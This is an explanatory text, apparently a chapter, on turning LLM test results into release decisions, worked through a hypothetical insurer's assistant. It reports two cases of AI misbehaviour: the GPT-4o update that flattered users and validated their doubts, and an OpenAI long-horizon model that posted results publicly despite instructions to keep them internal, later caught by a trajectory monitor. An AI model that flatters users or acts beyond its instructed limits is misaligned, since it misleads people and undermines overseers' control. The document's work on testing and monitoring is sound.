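Customers did not write their messages to test a model, so replaying them raises privacy concerns. OpenAI's study used only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. OpenAI excluded temporary chats and business accounts, automatically removed account details and other identifying information, and published only overall rates. WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published.

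An insurer's duties are likely to be stricter because claims contain health details. European data protection law requires a legal basis for each use of personal data and adds conditions for health data. Permission to answer a customer's question may not cover storing it for tests. Before collecting logs, the insurer should establish whether it may use them for testing, how long it will keep them and who may read them. If the candidate or the grader runs on another company's servers, replay also sends the conversations there, and the contract with that company has to allow it.

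These rules also affect the results. OpenAI's rates cover only the users and kinds of conversation left after its exclusions. If the brokers' contracts kept their messages out of the insurer's replay, the test would show the website's failure rate of 0.4% instead of the overall 0.86%. The insurer would need to test the portal separately, using questions written by brokers who have agreed to help.

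Removing personal details can also change how the model behaves. A message that begins "My name is [NAME] and my policy number is [NUMBER]" doesn't look like a real message, and the model may ask for the missing details or treat the prompt as a test. Replacing each detail with an invented one of the same kind avoids this, as long as the stored policy record contains the same invented name and number. The insurer can check the effect of the replacements on a small sample of messages from customers who have given permission, replaying each message once with its original details and once with the invented ones.

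## Turning test results into a release decision

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The measurements from the company's tests had looked good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update.

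### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them and evaluates the resulting model. This update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and its changes included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

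The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new model with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new signal had also rewarded in training. If flattery earns more approval, a larger A/B test would only have made the update look better.

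Expert testers also talk to each new model before release. Some said this one felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the numbers when they conflicted with the testers' impressions.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

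Before the rollback, the tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. After the rollback, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

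In a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's biggest miss was giving automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than its testers' concerns. That seems right for this release, but it is hard to generalize because OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they have such doubts about most updates, a tester's report that a model feels "slightly off" is weak evidence of a problem.

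### Kinds of release criterion

A release criterion is a rule, fixed before testing, that says which results permit release. A developer needs several kinds:

| Criterion | Rule | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | the upper confidence bound on a failure rate is below a fixed limit | failures that are too common, however bad the baseline is |
| No meaningful worsening | the upper bound on the candidate's failure rate minus the baseline's is below a fixed margin | losing something that already works |
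| Floor | the worst slice or wording reaches a minimum score | a good average that hides a badly served group |
| Veto | a named person can hold back the model for a written reason | failures that nobody thought to measure |

A ceiling should apply to the upper bound rather than the measured rate, because otherwise a developer could pass more easily by testing less. The assistant failed on 8 of the insurer's 2,000 tickets, a rate of 0.4% with an upper bound of 0.72%, so it would pass a ceiling of 1% but fail one of 0.5%.

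Comparing each candidate only with its predecessor allows performance to decline slowly. If the allowed margin is 0.5 points, a candidate whose failure rate is 0.2 points higher than its predecessor's can pass. After ten such releases, the failure rate would be 2 points higher, even though every release met the criterion. A ceiling on the failure rate prevents this, and so does an occasional comparison with a much older version.

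A floor would have stopped the insurer's candidate, which averaged 95% across wording styles but scored 85% on text pasted from the web form. Only a veto could have stopped the GPT-4o release, because there was no sycophancy test to apply the numerical criteria to.

### A non-inferiority test

Suppose the insurer already has an assistant in use. It fails on 100 of 5,000 test prompts (2.0%), and a new candidate fails on 115 of another 5,000 (2.3%). The standard error of the difference is

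$$\sqrt{\frac{0.020\times0.980}{5000}+\frac{0.023\times0.977}{5000}}\approx0.0029,$$

or 0.29 percentage points. The measured difference of 0.3 points is about one standard error, and a conventional test gives a p-value of 0.30. A developer could truthfully report that the models do not differ significantly. But the same data are also compatible with a serious decline. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the worsening is

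$$0.3+1.645\times0.29\approx0.78\text{ percentage points},$$

which would mean 7,800 additional failures a day at a million prompts.

In a non-inferiority test, the candidate passes only if this upper bound is below a margin the developer chose beforehand. With a margin of 0.5 points, the candidate fails. The test was too small to rule out that the candidate is worse by more than 0.5 points, but it didn't show that the candidate is that much worse. Even if both models had a true failure rate of 2.0%, the candidate would pass a test of this size only 56% of the time. The insurer would need about 9,700 prompts for each model to raise this to 80%.

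It can save some of that work by giving both models the same prompts. Suppose that both models fail on 70 of 5,000 prompts, the baseline alone on 30 and the candidate alone on 45. The failure rates are again 2.0% and 2.3%, but the standard error is now

$$\frac{1}{5000}\sqrt{45+30-\frac{(45-30)^2}{5000}}\approx0.0017,$$

and the upper bound falls to 0.58 points. The candidate still fails, though by much less.

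With a very large test, a candidate can be statistically significantly worse and still pass. If the failure rates were 2.0% and 2.2% on 100,000 prompts each, the p-value would be about 0.002, but the upper bound on the worsening would be only 0.31 points. That outcome is fine if the insurer can accept a worsening of 0.5 points. The insurer should therefore base the margin on the cost of the failures, not on what the available test can meet.

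### False alarms when testing many slices

The opposite danger arises when a developer compares two models on many slices. If the insurer tests 100 slices for a worsening at the 5% level, about five will raise an alarm even if nothing has changed. If the slices are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx99.4\%.$$

Developers might then spend a week looking for a nonexistent fault in replies about motorcycles. After a few such weeks, they may stop taking the alarms seriously.

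The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The insurer then flags a slice only if its p-value is below $0.05/100=0.0005$. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it also makes real problems easier to miss. Suppose the failure rate on Polish prompts rises from 2% to 5%, and the insurer tests each model on 500 of them. It would detect the change about 83% of the time without the correction and about 24% of the time with it.

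The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The insurer sorts the 100 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.1%. It flags the slice with that p-value and all those before it. For independent tests, on average at most 10% of the flagged slices are false alarms. This suits a list of problems for developers to investigate, since they can tolerate checking a few false alarms.

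For a release decision, confirming alarms on fresh prompts is often better. The insurer can flag slices at the 5% level, then retest only those at the 1% level, using 1,000 new prompts per slice for each model. If nothing has really changed, the expected number of confirmed false alarms is $100\times0.05\times0.01=0.05$, the same as with Bonferroni. The insurer would now detect the problem in Polish about 75% of the time. The second round takes about 6,000 new prompts, compared with 50,000 in the first.

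The corrections apply to alarms. They are unnecessary when a candidate must meet every requirement, such as a ceiling, a margin and a limit on unsafe replies. If the candidate really exceeds the ceiling, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. Adding other tests can't increase its chance of release, but does increase the chance of stopping a good model.

### Severity and thresholds

The insurer can derive a ceiling from the number of failures that it is willing to accept:

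$$\text{ceiling}=\frac{\text{acceptable failures per day}}{\text{prompts per day}}.$$

A company that sends a million replies a day might accept 20,000 that are curt but correct, which sets the maximum rate for that failure at 2%. It might accept only 500 replies with a wrong deadline, or 0.05%, because that error can make a customer lose a claim. By the rule of three, a test would need about 6,000 replies with no wrong deadlines to support the 0.05% limit with 95% confidence.

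The insurer might accept at most one leaked medical file a year, or one in 365 million replies. Showing that the rate is no higher would take over a billion test replies without a leak, which is more than any test before release can produce. The insurer therefore has to prevent the leak outside the model, for example by letting the lookup tool open only the record of the customer who is logged in. It can then test that restriction like any other software.

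IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, uses the term "hard gates" for non-negotiable thresholds. For illegal content and subjects such as self-harm, it recommends allowing no failures on the test set. The kit acknowledges that an application that passes may still fail in unusual cases. Passing a hard gate therefore shows that the developer has dealt with the failures it knows about, but provides little information about the failure rate in use.

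The kit's example of a less strict threshold comes from Litmus, a service with 1,600 test prompts for Singapore's government chatbots. By default, Litmus requires 95% of responses to be safe, because most users don't attack a chatbot and no chatbot can resist every attack. But a single piece of harmful specialised advice requires investigation regardless of the overall score.

### Why the criteria come before the results

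IMDA asks developers to set thresholds before testing so that they don't adjust them to fit the results. After a test, a team can excuse almost any failure by deciding that the prompt was unfair, that the grader was too strict or that customers rarely ask about the subject. Each of these may be true, but developers look for such reasons mainly when a model has failed.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Suppose a candidate slightly above the ceiling has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the insurer retrains ten times without improving the model, the chance that at least one version passes is $1-0.95^{10}\approx40\%$. The insurer should use one set of prompts to develop the model and keep another for the final test. It should also record every attempt at the final test, and tighten the criterion if there are many.

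The kit allows a developer to change a threshold after testing, as long as it documents the evidence. The developer may tighten the threshold if the remaining failures are worse than expected, since even a score of 99% can be unacceptable if the other 1% is dangerous. It may relax the threshold if the failures are harmless or another safeguard contains them. Tightening a threshold carries little risk of self-deception, but before a developer relaxes one, the insurer could require it to get approval from someone outside the development team and then apply the new threshold to a fresh test.

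### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

A staged release limits how many people a missed failure can reach. The insurer could start with 1% of its website customers, move to 10% after a week, and then include everyone. It should randomize by customer rather than by message, so that nobody switches models in the middle of a conversation.

The website receives 900,000 prompts a day, so the first stage would produce 63,000 replies in a week. A failure that affects one reply in 10,000 would almost certainly occur at least once (99.8%), but one that affects one in a million would have only a 6% chance. Someone also has to notice the failure. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone, but the trial did not catch the problem because the metrics measured approval. The insurer should run its graders on the live replies, have people read the flagged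 replies and a random sample, and give customers an easy way to complain.

Checking the results daily raises the chance of a false alarm, just as checking many slices does. If each daily check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in two weeks would be 51%. Requiring an alarm on two days in a row would cut this to about 3%. Some failures are too serious to wait for a second alarm, so the insurer should stop the release after a single confirmed leak.

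The insurer should write down the conditions for both release and rollback in advance. It must keep the previous model, system prompt and template ready to run, and should practise switching back. On the first release there is no previous assistant, so rollback means sending the questions to employees again, and enough of them must be on duty. Switching back doesn't correct the replies that customers have already received. If the assistant has given 300 people the wrong deadline, the insurer needs logs to find and contact them.

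A staged release exposes some customers to failures that more testing might have found, so it is no excuse for weak tests.

### Tests built from incidents

Developers can turn a failure in use into a test for later models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited and monitored use inside OpenAI, the model took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had not captured. For example, it published results on a public website despite instructions to post them only internally.

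OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole course of a task instead of one action at a time. When it replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

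OpenAI also reports that improving the model on tests derived from incidents led to safer behaviour in use. This is encouraging, because the model could have learned to handle only the known cases. But OpenAI gives no figures, and the model and its safeguards changed together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the tests contributed.

As OpenAI notes, a replay doesn't always reproduce the original failure. If the old model repeated a mistake in 30% of replays, three clean replays of a new model would be weak evidence that the mistake was fixed, since an unchanged model would produce them 34% of the time. Before testing the new model, the developer should replay the incident many times through the old one to measure how often it fails.

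Suppose a customer complains that the insurer's assistant told her that her policy covers dental treatment for her rabbit, which it doesn't. The insurer could proceed as follows:

1. Replay the conversation 100 times through the model that made the mistake.
2. Write 60 variants with other animals, treatments and wordings, and have employees check the right answers.
3. Use 30 of the variants to find and fix the problem.
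4. Test the repaired model on the other 30, and keep those out of all later training.

The collection of past incidents will grow, but like any set of hard prompts, it can't be used to estimate how often the model will fail after release.

### Official guidance

Among recent official documents, Singapore's kit is the most specific on how to judge results. IMDA says that no single threshold can suit every application, and suggests several comparisons for developers who have no absolute limit. An application should be at least as safe as its base model and its previous version. If it takes over work from people, it should do at least as well as they did. According to the kit, fine-tuning makes bad output more likely because it can erode a model's safeguards. Developers should repeat the tests after a significant change, such as a new model or system prompt.

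No finite test can prove that a new version is at least as safe as the old one, so a developer who follows this advice still has to choose a margin. The kit recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one, which are small samples for detecting rare failures. Even if 50 replies are all clean, the failure rate could still be almost 6%.

A footnote in the kit wrongly gives roughly 10,000 prompts as enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is only 63%. Raising it to 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

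In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers how to define an evaluation's aim, choose and run benchmarks, and analyse and report the results. NIST says that automated benchmark evaluations can't meet every objective but may be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

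NIST's February statistical report recommends analysing results with a statistical model that accounts for differences between questions. In the report's tests on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, this approach often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. A second draft, from August, may be closer to the insurer's needs. It proposes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

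International guidance on automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026) explicitly excludes adversarial testing, how to build an evaluation, and how to interpret results, so a developer could follow it closely and still not know whether to release its model.

An insurer that operates in the European Union should also check whether its fine-tuning makes it a provider of the model, with duties of its own, under the AI Act rules in force at the time of release.

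### Do gates and vetoes slow useful releases?

Release criteria do sometimes stop good models, and the resulting delay can do considerable harm. If each of 20 independent criteria had a 5% chance of stopping a good model, at least one would stop it 64% of the time. Customers would then have to keep using the old assistant. If the new model would cut the failure rate by half a percentage point, then at a million uses a day, each day of delay would lead to 5,000 avoidable failures. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards for its long-running model conservative, and has since been tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

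Another objection to vetoes is that they depend on one person's judgement. A cautious tester could block every release, and developers might learn to avoid that tester. OpenAI promised to block releases on qualitative signals without specifying how strong a signal has to be.

These are good reasons to have few gates that stop a release automatically. The insurer could reserve them for serious failures and treat the other criteria as alarms that require a second test. It can also use larger tests to lower each gate's chance of a false stop. If that chance is 1% for each of 20 gates, the chance of at least one false stop is 18%.

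A veto should last only as long as it takes to check the concern. The tester writes down what seems wrong, with two or three examples, and the team has, say, three working days to turn these into a small test. If the candidate does no worse than the baseline, the veto ends. Before GPT-4o's release, this rule would have required the team to find out what testers meant by "slightly off". A few days' delay would have done little harm compared with withdrawing the model from all users, although nobody can know whether the testers would have identified the sycophancy in that time.

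The insurer should also record each veto and whether it uncovered a real problem. The testers' doubts deserve less weight if nine out of ten vetoes did not, but if half of them did, the numerical tests are missing real problems.

### The insurer's test plan

For its first release, the insurer's baseline is the model before fine-tuning. Both models run on the live servers at a temperature of 0.7, with the website's or the portal's system prompt. If the insurer had many more settings to cover, it could use a pairwise design. All confidence bounds are one-sided at 95%.

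| Test | Prompts | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 4,500 messages from the shadow test | upper bound on failures below 1% |
| Broker portal | 2,000 questions from brokers | upper bound on failures below 1% |
| Baseline | the same 4,500 website messages | upper bound on worsening below 0.5 points |
| Slices | 500 for each of 20 subjects and languages | no worsening confirmed on fresh prompts |
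| Wording | 200 questions in five styles | at least 90% correct in the worst style, measured on fresh questions |
| Cues | 200 questions with and without each cue | upper bound on the effect below 4 points |
| Harmful requests | 1,000 with the ticket header | upper bound on worsening below 1 point |
| Other customers' files | 3,000 attempts to obtain one | no leaks |
| Hands-on testing | ten employees for two days | no open veto |

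Suppose that the tests give these results:

| Test | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 18 failures (0.4%), upper bound 0.59% | release |
| Broker portal | 100 failures (5%), upper bound 5.9% | hold back |
| Baseline | baseline alone fails on 32, candidate alone on 9 | release |
| Slices | one alarm, not confirmed | release |
| Wording | 85% on text from the web form | leave these messages to employees |
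| Cues | "LEGACY" adds 7 points, upper bound 10 | remove the word from the header and test again |
| Harmful requests | baseline alone fails on 5, candidate alone on 4 | release |
| Other customers' files | no leaks | release, with access limited to the customer's own record |
| Hands-on testing | a tester finds the assistant too ready to agree | check, then lift the veto |

To check the tester's concern, the team writes 400 conversations in which a customer disputes a correct refusal of cover. The candidate reverses the refusal in 6 of them and the baseline in 7, so the veto ends after two days.

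If a single test had covered both the website and the broker portal in proportion to their traffic, the overall failure rate would have been 0.86%. A developer looking only at that rate would have thought the assistant good enough for both. With separate criteria for each, the insurer can release the assistant on the website, starting with 1% of customers, and continue to staff the broker portal with employees.

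Removing "LEGACY" from the header doesn't change the weights, so the insurer needs to repeat only the tests that use the header. Improving the assistant for brokers will probably take more training. That would produce a new candidate, and the insurer would have to rerun the whole plan, including the tests that the current one passed.
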